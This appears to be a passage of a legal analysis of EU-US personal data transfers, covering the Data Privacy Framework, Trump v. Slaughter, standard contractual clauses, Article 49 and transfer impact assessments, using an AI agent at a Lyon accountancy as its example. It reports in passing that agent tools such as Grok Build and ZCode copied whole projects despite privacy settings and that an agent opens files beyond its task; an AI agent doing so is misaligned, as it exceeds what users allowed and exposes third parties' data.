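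Only companies under the authority of the Department of Transportation or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can certify. This excludes banks, insurers and non-profit organisations, among others. The FTC can take action against most certified companies that break their promises.

The European Data Protection Board's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework F.A.Q. for European businesses* (2026) tells exporters to check the official list on the US Department of Commerce's website before they send anything. The list shows which certifications are active, what they cover, and which companies have dropped out and why.

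Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Microsoft all have to check the provider's certification using the legal name of the company that receives the files, not just a brand name, because a parent company's certification doesn't always cover its subsidiaries. A firm that uses Anthropic's models through Microsoft may have to look up both companies. Last year's result no longer holds if the provider has since failed to renew its certification.

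Before sending staff data, the exporter also needs to check whether the receiving company's certification covers "HR data", meaning personal data collected in an employment relationship, because some certifications leave it out. The exporter can still send HR data under such a certification if it covers the data as another type and the company has promised in its privacy policy to follow European regulators' advice on the data. Whether or not the certification covers HR data, the exporter must tell the company that the transfer includes it.

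That last duty is awkward with an agent, because the firm may not know beforehand that the agent will open staff files. A cautious firm would choose a provider whose certification covers HR data and warn the provider at the outset that uploads may include such data.

### What certification leaves out

Certification gives the exporter a transfer route, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, including data minimisation. A firm also needs a data processing agreement with any provider that acts as its processor. An employee who uses a private subscription at work bypasses the firm's agreement, so the upload will usually break the GDPR even if the provider is certified.

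If the provider is a controller, the firm needs a legal basis for disclosing the data to the provider. The firm must also tell the people concerned who receives their data and that the transfer relies on the DPF. It could hardly do so for a background copy it didn't know about.

Some of the companies an agent contacts may be outside the DPF. The translation service it found for the Polish invoice, for example, may not have certified. The companies in China and Singapore behind ZCode can't use the DPF to receive European data, because it covers only recipients in the United States.

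A certified provider may pass data on to sub-processors. It must ensure that they protect the data equally well, and it remains fully liable to the customer if they don't. The data can still go to many countries. For example, OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* gives 11 countries, including India and Singapore, for Merge API, a company that business customers can choose to use. OpenAI may also share samples of customer content with sub-processors if its models flag the content as violating its policies.

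### Why the two earlier frameworks fell

Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who founded noyb, brought the proceedings that ended both earlier frameworks. The first, Safe Harbor, dated from 2000 and consisted of little more than companies' own promises. Nash (2025) explains in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that Safe Harbor left US surveillance powers untouched, and the Court of Justice annulled it in 2015 in *Schrems I*.

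Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield, added stricter rules for companies and an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance. The EU Court of Justice annulled it in July 2020 in *Schrems II* because the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies, and because US law still allowed disproportionate bulk access to Europeans' data.

The test in these cases was whether the United States offered protection "essentially equivalent to that guaranteed within the European Union". A country can pass without copying the GDPR or setting up the same institutions, but its safeguards have to protect people to much the same degree. The United States failed because its surveillance went too far and Europeans had no independent body that could order a remedy. The Court did not base either decision on how American companies treated the data.

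### The review court and the oversight board

President Biden issued Executive Order 14086 in response to *Schrems II*. The order restricted surveillance and led to the creation of the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC), which hears complaints from people in the EU and certain other places. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence first investigates each complaint, and the DPRC can then review the outcome.

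The DPRC belongs to the Department of Justice and is not an ordinary federal court. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, by Christakis, Propp and Swire, explains that this is because federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, and many people who suspect secret surveillance can't do that.

A Justice Department regulation protects the independence of the Data Protection Review Court. The attorney general appoints the judges from outside the government for fixed, renewable terms, but may not supervise their daily work and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. The judges can examine classified material, and their decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

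The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal watchdog that reported on the agencies' policies in September 2025, is supposed to oversee this system. The attorney general must also consult it before appointing a judge. President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members early in 2025. That November it had no quorum, and Nash thought it probably couldn't open new investigations.

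The dismissed members sued. According to Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), an appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar dispute over the FTC. The order and the regulation that form the DPRC's legal basis were both still in force in the summer of 2026.

### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, the French MP who chaired the hearing with Microsoft, Google and AWS, asked the EU's General Court to annul the DPF. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed to the higher Court of Justice on 31 October, on four grounds listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025).

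| Latombe's argument | The General Court's answer | The appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The DPRC is not independent of the government | The rules on appointing and dismissing its judges protect them well enough | The General Court misjudged the rules and distorted the evidence |
| No law established the DPRC, only an order and a regulation | The safeguards in the text matter, not the kind of text | The kind of text matters too |
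| US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval | Review afterwards is enough under *Schrems II* | European case law requires approval beforehand |
| The president may secretly add purposes for bulk collection | This does not breach the requirements of human rights case law | The reasoning is contradictory and wrong in law |
| US law has no general ban on important decisions made solely by computer | The GDPR or US laws for particular sectors cover most cases | Not appealed |

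The dispute over prior approval may be Latombe's best chance. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required an independent body to authorise bulk interception at the outset. The General Court distinguished that case from Latombe's, but Nash considers the General Court's reading of the principles quite narrow and doubts whether the Court of Justice would share it.

The General Court judged the DPF as it stood in July 2023, because in an action for annulment, a court examines whether a decision was lawful when the Commission adopted it. The judgment is therefore good evidence that the DPF was lawful at the start but weak evidence that it still is. For example, the General Court relied on the rule that the oversight board must be bipartisan as evidence that appointments to the DPRC were impartial. The president had dismissed the board's Democrats by the time of the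 judgment, but the court couldn't take that into account.

The Court of Justice might also dismiss the appeal without deciding these points, because the General Court never settled whether Latombe was entitled to sue. Duball reports that the appeal had still not been decided by 19 November 2026. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, could not say when the judgment would come.

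### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump did not accuse them of any of these, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional, because officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will.

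noyb called on the Commission to withdraw the DPF the same day. Its argument, in noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* and in a letter sent the next day, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), has five steps:

1. The EU treaties require an independent authority to supervise data protection.
2. A country with an adequacy decision must offer essentially equivalent protection, so it needs an independent authority too.
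3. The Commission relied on the FTC as that authority.
4. The president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will, so the FTC is no longer independent.
5. No other US authority can replace it. The Department of Transportation covers only its own sector and is also under the president's control.

The Commission clearly relied on the FTC. noyb counts 259 references to the agency in the decision. In a letter to the Commission on 31 July 2026, EDPB chair Talus points out that the decision even mentions the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal (*US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*).

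It is less certain whether an adequacy decision requires an independent authority. The GDPR requires the Commission to take the existence of such an authority into account. Talus calls this "one of the key elements", but other factors could in principle outweigh it. Verfassungsblog, however, treats independence as a precondition. It cites a 2011 judgment against Germany, in which the Court of Justice held that authorities supervising private companies must be free from political influence. That judgment was about authorities inside the EU, but it shows how much weight the Court gives to independence.

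Alex Greenstein, who runs the DPF at the US Department of Commerce, answered the critics at a conference in November 2026. He saw no practical impact, because the FTC still can, and must, enforce companies' promises. He added that few complaints should reach the agency, since a person first complains to the company and can then use an independent complaints body or binding arbitration.

noyb objects that the FTC lacks independence, but Greenstein's reply addresses only its powers. If the FTC investigated an AI company with allies in the White House, the president could dismiss the commissioners who supported the investigation. Complaints bodies and arbitrators are a poor substitute when a provider secretly copies a whole folder, because people who don't know about the copy won't complain.

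At the same conference, Klingvall called the Commission's review an "ongoing assessment" and largely shared Greenstein's confidence. Talus had asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the DPF, but it is unclear whether the Commission has answered. A coalition of civil-society groups and academics went further in EDRi's *The credibility of the EUs adequacy framework* (2026) and demanded a public reassessment and publication of the Commission's legal analysis. The coalition argues that the GDPR obliges the Commission to act without waiting for a court if the conditions for adequacy no longer hold.

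An executive order might repair some of the damage. Verfassungsblog suggests that the president could promise not to interfere with the part of the FTC that protects European data, much as the existing order protects the DPRC, but considers this unlikely.

### Does the ruling reach the review court?

noyb also applies the ruling to the DPRC. If Congress can't create an independent body within the executive, noyb reasons, a president can't create one by order either. Any president could revoke the order anyway.

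Christakis and his co-authors disagree for three reasons. First, the Supreme Court restricted what Congress may impose on a president, while the DPRC's protection comes from limits the executive has placed on itself. Under older case law, such as the Watergate case *United States v. Nixon*, the executive must obey its own regulations while they are in force. Second, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether judges outside the ordinary federal courts may be protected from dismissal. Third, it did not overturn earlier rulings that allow such protection for lower-ranking officials, and Christakis and his co-authors believe the DPRC's judges belong to that group.

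This account of what the Supreme Court decided is convincing, but it is less reassuring about the future, because the protection lasts only until the executive changes its own rules. A president could repeal the regulation, though not immediately, because repeal requires a public procedure. The account also comes from people with a stake in the question, who proposed a design of this kind in 2022.

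The ruling's effect on the oversight board is even less clear. noyb believes the board has lost its independence too. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the ruling is likely to cover commissions that can sue in federal court, issue binding regulations and adjudicate claims. The oversight board mainly investigates and advises, so it may not belong in that group. But the president had already dismissed most of its members in 2025.

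Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July, according to Rath's *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026). By 19 November he had not filed it. Nash expects the next major case to start with a challenge to a national data protection authority. That challenge would have to go through a national court before it reached the Court of Justice. This route would take longer than Latombe's direct action, but the judges could examine how the American safeguards work now.

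### The day after an annulment

The DPF remains in force, and exporters can rely on it for uploads to certified companies, until the Commission repeals it or the Court of Justice annuls it. *Schrems II* took effect without a grace period, and noyb wants the Commission to plan an orderly exit to avoid another "compliance cliff".

If the Court annulled the DPF, the agent in Lyon would keep uploading files, because nothing in its software depends on the legal status of the upload. It would send the next invoice it opened to Virginia, and the firm would have no legal mechanism for that transfer if it had relied only on the DPF. Continuing an old conversation would cause the same problem. Software that works like Codex resends the earlier files with every request, so an invoice first uploaded before the judgment would leave France again after it.

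The firm's next options would depend on why the Court had annulled the DPF. If the reason was the FTC's loss of independence, SCCs would probably remain available, because they don't depend on the FTC. European regulators supervise the exporter, and people can enforce the contract themselves. Christakis and colleagues add that the DPRC would stay open to Europeans, because a separate decision by the attorney general gives them access.

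An annulment over surveillance would be much more serious than one based only on the FTC. SCCs don't bind the US government, so data sent under them would be exposed to the same surveillance that the Court had just found excessive. All four grounds of Latombe's appeal concern surveillance or the remedy for it, so the appeal threatens more transfers, even though *Slaughter* has received most of the attention in 2026.

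*Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (Zivkovic, Aleksiev and Holmstrand, 2026) advises companies that use the DPF to consider reviewing their fallback arrangements. The Lyon firm should check whether its contract already contains SCCs that would apply if the DPF were invalidated. If it signed with the provider's Irish subsidiary, it should ask what legal basis the subsidiary would use to send files to its American parent. The firm would then also have to correct any privacy notice that names the DPF as the basis for the transfer. Without a valid fallback, it would have to stop the agent from sending personal data to the United States, even if the agent had matched only 16 of the 40 invoices.

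## Standard contractual clauses, provider terms and the exceptions

If the Court annulled the DPF, most exporters would fall back on standard contractual clauses (SCCs). The European Commission wrote these terms, and the exporter and importer sign them unchanged, although they may add terms that don't contradict them. According to InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026), most transfers without an adequacy decision already use SCCs. Some contracts name both the DPF and SCCs. For example, BRYTER's *Addendum Claude*, which covers software that runs on Anthropic's models, relies on the DPF first and on SCCs as a fallback.

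Other safeguards are less common. Binding corporate rules are internal rules that a regulator approves for one corporate group. Certification became usable only in 2026, when the EDPB approved the Europrivacy scheme for transfers.

### The four modules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021) contains the current clauses. They come in four modules, and the parties choose according to their roles:

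- **Module One** is for a controller that sends data to another controller. It would apply if a provider used the files for its own purposes, such as training.
- **Module Two** is for a controller that sends data to a processor. It fits the Lyon firm's own payroll.
- **Module Three** is for a processor that sends data to another processor. It fits records that the firm handles for a client.
- **Module Four** is for a processor that sends data to the controller that hired it, for example if the firm kept the books of an American company and sent them back.

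A business customer of an agent provider therefore needs Module Two, Module Three or both. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* includes both, and a customer who accepts the company's commercial terms accepts the addendum automatically, according to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*

The Lyon firm would sign with an Irish company, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic each use one to serve business customers in the EEA. The Irish company should then have SCCs with its American affiliates. In OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the Irish company promises to transfer data onward only under SCCs or an adequacy decision. Anthropic's addendum names the Anthropic company that signed the contract as the importer, but for the Lyon firm that is the Irish company, which can't be an importer because it is in the EEA. The firm would have to ask what the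 Irish company has signed with its parent. If a regulator treated the firm as the exporter because its software sends files straight to Virginia, the firm might have no SCCs with the company that receives them.

### Importers already bound by the GDPR

The Commission's decision allows use of the 2021 clauses only if the GDPR does not already apply to the importer's processing. Uploading data to an American provider that is itself subject to the GDPR is still a transfer, so the exporter needs a transfer mechanism but has no clauses designed for this case.

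The Commission announced in 2024 that it would write another set of clauses for these importers. It planned to adopt them in the second quarter of 2025 but missed that date. OpenAI's and Anthropic's addenda still refer to the 2021 clauses. Signing those seems better than signing nothing, because it gives the people whose data is in the files rights they can enforce. A strict regulator could still object that the exporter used the wrong clauses.

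### Filling in the annex for the Lyon folder

SCCs cover a transfer "as specified in Annex I.B", a form in which the parties describe the data. The Lyon firm could easily complete it for the 40 invoices, but would have much more trouble describing what an agent with access to the whole folder might send.

| Entry in the annex | The 40 invoices | An agent that may open any file |
|---|---|---|
| People concerned | Suppliers and their contacts | Employees, clients, clients' staff, 20,000 customers and anyone else named in a file |
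| Categories of data | Names, addresses, amounts, bank details | Anything in the folder |
| Sensitive data and safeguards | None | Health data in the sick notes, and whatever else turns up |
| Frequency | Once a month | Continuous, often with the same file many times in a session |
| Purpose | Matching invoices with payments | Matching invoices with payments |
| Retention | 30 days | 30 days for ordinary requests, unknown for a background copy |

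Describing the data in the annex as "anything in the folder" would not help a regulator or an employee find out what had left the office. It would also weaken the rest of the contract. Under Module Two, the importer must apply the safeguards that the annex lists for sensitive data, and nobody can choose suitable safeguards for files they haven't identified. The purpose is the same in both columns, although most of the folder has nothing to do with it. An accurate annex would therefore document the firm's breach of data minimisation.

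The providers' ready-made annexes are just as vague. OpenAI lists names, contact details, demographic information and any other information that users provide in unstructured data. It says customers are not meant to send sensitive data, but allows for users who include some "unexpectedly". A firm that knows a folder contains sick notes can hardly call their inclusion unexpected. Anthropic leaves the categories of data to the customer and enters "None" for special categories, which would be wrong once the agent opened a sick note.

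A broad annex isn't necessarily invalid. The Commission requires "specific (and not generic) terms" in the separate annex on security measures, and it lets one appendix cover several transfers if the parties can still tell them apart. The firm could ask for a narrower description, such as "supplier invoices and bank records", but if the agent then uploaded a payroll file, it would fall outside the description and arguably outside the SCCs. The annex can be both specific and accurate only if the software keeps the agent away from other files.

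### Instructions and sub-processors

Under Module Two, the provider may process data only on the exporter's documented instructions. In OpenAI's addendum, the settings a customer chooses in the service count as instructions. An accountant who switches on an outside tool may therefore be instructing OpenAI, on the firm's behalf, to send data to that tool's maker.

An onward transfer to a company outside the EEA requires both an instruction and a valid basis, such as the company's agreement to the SCCs or an adequacy decision. The translation service that the agent found for the Polish invoice would rarely have such a basis. If the software on the office computer contacted the service directly, the provider's SCCs would not apply, because the provider would not have disclosed anything.

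The exporter can either approve each sub-processor individually or approve a list and object to later changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a list. OpenAI gives customers 30 days to object, while Anthropic gives them 15 and treats silence as consent. If OpenAI and the customer can't agree, either of them may end the services that need the new sub-processor. A small customer that objects to a change can usually do little more than stop using the affected services.

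The lists show that a file may be processed in many countries. OpenAI's list names 23 countries where Microsoft may process data, and a contractor in the Philippines that moderates content. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, reproduces entries from Anthropic's list that give the location of Amazon, Google and Microsoft only as "Worldwide". A firm can hardly check the law of a destination country if the list doesn't name it.

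### Local law and government requests

In Clause 14, the parties promise that they have no reason to believe the law of the importer's country prevents the importer from complying with the SCCs. They must document the basis for that promise in a transfer impact assessment. If the law changes, the importer must tell the exporter, which must then find further protection or suspend the transfer.

Clause 15 applies when an authority demands the data. The importer must:

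1. notify the exporter and, where possible, the person concerned;
2. try to get a waiver if the law forbids notification;
3. check whether the demand is lawful, and contest it if there are reasonable grounds to think it isn't;
4. ask for the demand to be suspended while a court decides;
5. disclose no more than the minimum the demand permits.

The duty to contest in Clause 15 protects against sloppy or excessive demands. It is weaker against lawful ones, because it depends on the law of the importer's own country, international law and comity. If a US judge has issued a valid warrant for the Lyon payroll, the provider may be able to hand it over without breaching the clause.

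### Business accounts and private accounts

These protections come with a business account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training models on business customers' content, and they exclude consumer use. OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* not to train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

Private accounts have different terms. When Anthropic (2025) let consumers choose whether their data could be used for training, the new terms applied to new and resumed chats and coding sessions, so an employee who resumed an old session would have brought any work files in it under those terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026) is available to individual subscribers, but it covers websites they publish through ChatGPT, not client invoices that an accountant uploads in an ordinary chat.

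A business customer who reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version has a contract with the cloud company rather than with Anthropic. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the cloud company is then the processor, so Anthropic's promises about retention don't determine how long the data is kept.

### What each promise covers

| Promise | What it limits | What it leaves open |
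|---|---|---|
| No training | Use of the files to build models | Storage, safety checks and human review |
| Zero data retention | Storage after the model has answered | Flagged content, stored files, outside tools |
| European storage | Where the provider keeps files | Where the model reads them |
| European processing | Where the model reads files | Account and usage data, outside tools |
| Sub-processor list | Which companies may help the provider | Services that the customer or agent connects |

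None of these promises limits what the agent software sends.

Zero data retention comes closest to what the Lyon firm might want. The provider processes the request and returns the answer without storing either. OpenAI offers it only to API customers it has approved. Anthropic offers it for its API, and separately for Claude Code on certain Enterprise accounts. A firm with an ordinary Team subscription can't get it.

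Whether zero retention applies also depends on how the software sends a file. It can apply if the program puts an invoice's text into its request to the model, but not if the program uploads the invoice to the provider's file storage. Both companies keep uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. The accountant sees the same answer on the screen either way. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that the arrangement doesn't cover.

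Anthropic has also withdrawn zero retention, by default, from its most capable models. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that serious misuse may be spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and discarding it would miss the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company as expecting the decision to be unpopular.

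OpenAI took the opposite position in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which describes a system that looks for patterns in content stored on the customer's own infrastructure and reports to OpenAI only the type and severity of a risk. Anthropic is introducing a similar option and has offered eligible customers temporary zero retention until that option is ready.

The two policies are more similar than the announcements suggest. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, and it keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years even under a zero-retention agreement. If the customer's "own infrastructure" is an account with Amazon or Microsoft, an American company still holds the logs.

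The standard 30-day retention period has exceptions too. If an employee uses Claude Code's feedback command, Anthropic receives the full conversation and keeps it for five years. Larger organisations can use Anthropic's Compliance API to review what their staff do with its products. The API also provides transcripts of sessions that ran on employees' own machines, and Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set its own period.

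OpenAI lets customers store content and run the model in Europe, but they need its approval and pay 10 per cent more for models released since March 2026. In June 2026, the ChatGPT Business plan, which a 12-person firm might buy, was not eligible for European storage. In most of the other regions OpenAI offers, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, it promises regional storage but may run the model elsewhere.

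The model provider's terms and standard contractual clauses largely don't cover third-party connectors. Many of these connectors use MCP, a standard for linking models to other services. OpenAI says that data sent to an MCP server is subject to the retention policy of whoever runs the server. Anthropic's terms disclaim responsibility for third-party features. If the agent sends an invoice through a connector to a bookkeeping service, the firm needs a separate contract with that service and, if the service is outside the EEA, a separate transfer route.

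### Can a contract close the gap?

Critics of standard contractual clauses (SCCs) point out that they bind only the companies that sign them. They do not bind the NSA, and a directive under Section 702 overrides a provider's promise to a customer in Lyon. SCCs also depend on the software doing what the contract requires. The privacy settings in Grok Build and ZCode did not stop either program from copying whole projects. A background copy would breach a clause that limits the provider to documented instructions, but the customer would have to discover the copy before it could complain.

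Defenders can reply that contracts change what companies do before anything goes wrong. A provider that has promised to contest unlawful demands needs lawyers to review the demands it receives. The exporter can audit the provider, suspend transfers and end the contract, and the people in the files can enforce many of the SCCs themselves. The new retention option is evidence for this view, because customers' obligations to others led to a change in the product. Anthropic says it designed the option with more than 100 customers after many, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule hard to accept.

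Those customers included some of the largest American banks, and the Lyon firm has no such influence. OpenAI allows one audit a year at the customer's expense and, where the law permits, may offer a summary of existing audit reports instead. Anthropic allows an extra audit if there are signs of non-compliance. A 12-person firm will most likely read a certificate rather than carry out an audit. Even a thorough audit in January would not reveal an upload that the provider switched on from its server in February.

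Anthropic's terms also put more of the liability on the customer. They limit each side's liability to the fees of the previous 12 months. Suppose the firm pays €4,000 a year and has to compensate 500 people with €100 each after a background copy. It would owe €50,000 but could recover at most €4,000 under the contract. SCCs override conflicting terms and let an exporter reclaim the importer's share of the compensation, but the firm might not be a party to any. Customers must also defend Anthropic, without that limit, against third-party claims about the data they submit, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

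A contract protects data best against carelessness by a provider that wants to keep its customers. It offers little protection against a lawful government order, and it can't describe an upload that neither party foresaw.

### The exceptions in Article 49

Without an adequacy decision or a safeguard such as standard contractual clauses, an exporter can transfer data only in the specific situations listed in Article 49 of the GDPR. These include when the person has explicitly consented and when the transfer is necessary for certain contracts or for legal claims. Regulators read these exceptions narrowly because people whose data are transferred under them lose the protection that the other routes provide.

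Consent must come from the person the data are about, after the exporter has explained the risks of a transfer without safeguards. The accountant can consent to uploading their own passport scan, but not on behalf of the plumber on an invoice, the employee in a sick note or the 20,000 customers. Clicking "I agree" in the agent software doesn't change this. The firm could ask everyone whose data are in the folder, but consent has to be specific, and the firm can't say in advance which files the agent will open. Employees' consent is also doubtful because they may not feel free to refuse their employer.

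The contract exception covers a transfer that is necessary for a contract with the person, or for one made in that person's interest. A travel agency can't book a hotel in New York without sending the guest's name there, but an accountant can match an invoice with a payment by hand, without an American server. The GDPR's preamble also limits this exception to occasional transfers, which rules out a monthly routine. In its 2018 guidelines on Article 49, the EDPB rejected the exception for a corporate group that moves its payroll administration to a third country for business reasons, and uploading payroll files to save time is hard to distinguish from that.

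As a last resort, an exporter can rely on its "compelling legitimate interests". The transfer must not be repetitive and may concern only a limited number of people, and the exporter must inform the regulator and the people concerned. This exception is a poor fit for an agent that sends the same files dozens of times in a session, and a worse fit for a background copy of 6,200 files.

Article 49 suits a single file with a known recipient. A client buying a flat in New York might ask the firm to send a tax return to an American bank, and could give explicit consent after hearing about the risks. Married couples in France normally file jointly, so the return would probably also name the client's spouse, who would have to consent separately.

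## Transfer impact assessments for an agent whose uploads are not known in advance

Standard contractual clauses (SCCs) do not bind foreign governments, so an exporter that relies on them has to find out whether the destination's authorities could make the importer break the clauses. The exporter records the answer in a transfer impact assessment (TIA), which it must finish before sending any data. The Lyon firm can describe its folder before the agent starts, but it can't say which part of the folder the agent will send.

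The duty comes from *Schrems II*, and the usual method from the EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021). The French data protection authority turned the method into a set of forms in the CNIL's *Practical Guide Transfer Impact Assessment* (2025), which is optional and leaves the analysis of foreign law to the exporter. Both documents use six steps:

1. Know the transfer: which data go where, and to whom.
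2. Identify the route under Chapter V.
3. Assess whether the destination's law and practice undermine that route.
4. If they do, add supplementary measures.
5. Take any formal steps that those measures require.
6. Re-evaluate at suitable intervals.

### When an exporter needs an assessment

An exporter needs a TIA if it relies on a safeguard under Article 46, such as SCCs or binding corporate rules, but not if it relies on an adequacy decision or an exception under Article 49. If the Lyon firm's provider has certified under the DPF, the firm can stop after the second step, although it must keep checking that the adequacy decision is still valid. The CNIL recommends writing down the reason for not doing a TIA.

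It is less clear whether a TIA is required when a contract names SCCs only as a fallback for the DPF. Three Swiss lawyers, Reeves, Schneider and Vasella (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, consider a TIA unnecessary while the SCCs are only a fallback, but acknowledge another view, that the SCCs themselves oblige the parties to carry one out. A firm has a practical reason to write one anyway, because if the Court annulled the DPF without a grace period, the firm would have to stop uploading until it had a TIA. The TIA can also be simpler to write while the DPF stands because, as Reeves and colleagues point out, the Commission's decision already covers part of the relevant US law.

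The exporter carries out the TIA with the importer's help. If the Lyon firm signed with the provider's Irish company, that company is normally the exporter and assesses the transfer to its American parent. The firm still has to check the assessment for its own payroll records, and the CNIL says that a conclusion or executive summary is not enough without concrete evidence. Where the firm's client is the controller, such as a baker whose books the firm keeps, the client also has to check the assessment, including its analysis of American surveillance law.

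### Describing a transfer that has not happened yet

Suppose the provider has not certified under the DPF, and the Lyon firm, as the exporter, has signed SCCs with it. The firm wants to run the agent in December 2026 and fills in the French form the day before the run.

The form covers some details that the annex to the SCCs does not, such as the format of the data, the number of people concerned and the share of the data that the exporter will send. The firm estimates that the 40 invoices and the bank records name 200 people. The table compares the firm's answers with what the agent sends after searching the whole folder for the seventeenth supplier.

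| Entry | The day before | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | The AI provider, United States | The same |
| Format | Plain text | The same |
| Health data | None | A sick note |
| People concerned | 200 | 200, plus everyone in the payroll lines |
| Share of the folder | Under 1 per cent | Unknown until somebody checks |
| Onward transfers | The provider's sub-processors | Also any outside tool the provider's server has called |

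The EDPB wants exporters to map their transfers before making them. If an agent uploads a sick note along with the rest of a folder, correcting the transfer impact assessment afterwards is therefore too late. Listing "the whole folder" in the assessment beforehand would cause the same data minimisation problem as listing it in the annex to the standard contractual clauses (SCCs).

An agent can also undermine the second step. The firm's SCCs cover its AI provider, but if the software in the office sends the Polish invoice to a translation service in India, the firm has a new importer in a new country and no legal route for the transfer. The CNIL lets an exporter amend its TIA or link a new one to it when the chain of recipients changes, but the exporter can do this only if someone notices the change.

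### Assessing US law

In the third step, the exporter looks for anything in the destination's law or practice that would prevent the importer from keeping its promises. A law that gives authorities access to data doesn't automatically do this. The EDPB accepts access that is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The French form breaks the test down into five questions:

- Are the rules on access clear, precise and accessible?
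- Is the access necessary and proportionate?
- Does an independent body supervise it?
- Does the authority have to be transparent and undergo regular monitoring?
- Do people of any nationality have an effective remedy?

Search warrants should be acceptable in the Lyon firm's assessment because a judge has to approve them. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2021) goes further and argues that a transfer impact assessment under the standard contractual clauses need only cover access that is not subject to judicial review. The CNIL, however, asks about access by police and tax authorities as well as intelligence agencies, so a French firm should still list warrants and explain why they are acceptable.

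Section 702 is more difficult. The EDPB used it as a worked example in 2021, soon after the Court of Justice held that it went beyond what was strictly necessary. Executive Order 14086 and the review court came later, and in 2023 the Commission found that US law, with these additions, adequately protected data sent to certified companies. The order's limits on surveillance apply whether or not a company is certified, so as long as the Commission's decision stands, the firm can cite it and conclude that its SCCs work without supplementary measures.

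If the Court annulled the decision because of surveillance, the firm could no longer rely on that argument. It would then have to show that US agencies do not apply Section 702 to transfers like its own, find measures that prevent the agencies from accessing the data, or stop uploading.

### What the lapse of Section 702 changes

A TIA written in December 2026 should treat Section 702 as if it were still in force, because the agencies can probably go on collecting under it until 17 March 2027 despite the lapse. The third step covers both the statute and the agencies' practice, and a TIA that said only that Section 702 was repealed would get the practice wrong.

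If the existing authorisations run out and Congress does nothing, the assessment becomes easier, because the individual court orders that Title I requires are much closer to European standards. The firm would still have to complete it. The EDPB warns exporters not to infer from a lack of legislation that the data are safe, and tells them to look for signs of incompatible practices. Collection under Executive Order 12333 would also continue.

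A later renewal would require a new assessment. The CNIL lists a change in the destination's law as a reason for an early review. The firm would have to read the new text closely, because Congress might change the definition of a covered provider again.

Renewal could also expose files that the agent uploaded while no such law was in effect. If the agent sends an invoice on 1 April 2027 and Congress restores Section 702 on 1 June, a provider that deleted the invoice after 30 days would have nothing to hand over, but a new directive could reach a background copy that the provider kept. The firm should therefore set its TIA to expire in mid-March 2027, or on the day of a renewal if that comes sooner. The French guide's example of a two-year interval between reviews would be far too long here.

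### The dispute over probability

If US law were again found inadequate, the Lyon firm might argue that no US agency will ever want to see an invoice for stationery. Regulators and practitioners have disagreed since 2020 about whether this argument is valid.

The EDPB's draft of November 2020 told exporters that, where no legislation governed access, they should not rely on "subjective factors such as the likelihood" of access. The summary of the final version, from June 2021, omits that warning, and the final text says much more about what authorities do in practice. An exporter may proceed without supplementary measures even if a problematic law might cover the transfer, provided it has "no reason to believe" that the authorities will apply the law to its data or its importer. The EDPB wants the exporter to prove this in a detailed report, based on objective, verifiable sources and endorsed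 by the exporter's legal representative.

Ignacio Gómez Navarro, the EDPB legal officer who was rapporteur for the text, interpreted it strictly in an interview that week. According to the IAPP's *EDPB rapporteur details board's thinking on supplementary measures*, he said that there would be no risk thresholds and that even one request would make supplementary measures necessary. He also told exporters to rely on past events rather than speculate about what might interest the authorities.

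VISCHER reads the same text as accepting a residual risk. In its experience, a reasonable TIA for the United States nearly always finds no relevant risk of access without legal recourse. The Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal has developed a method to quantify that risk by dividing it into 19 conditions, which the user assesses in a spreadsheet (Rosenthal, 2025). He calls the method the standard procedure in Switzerland, where banks and public authorities use it.

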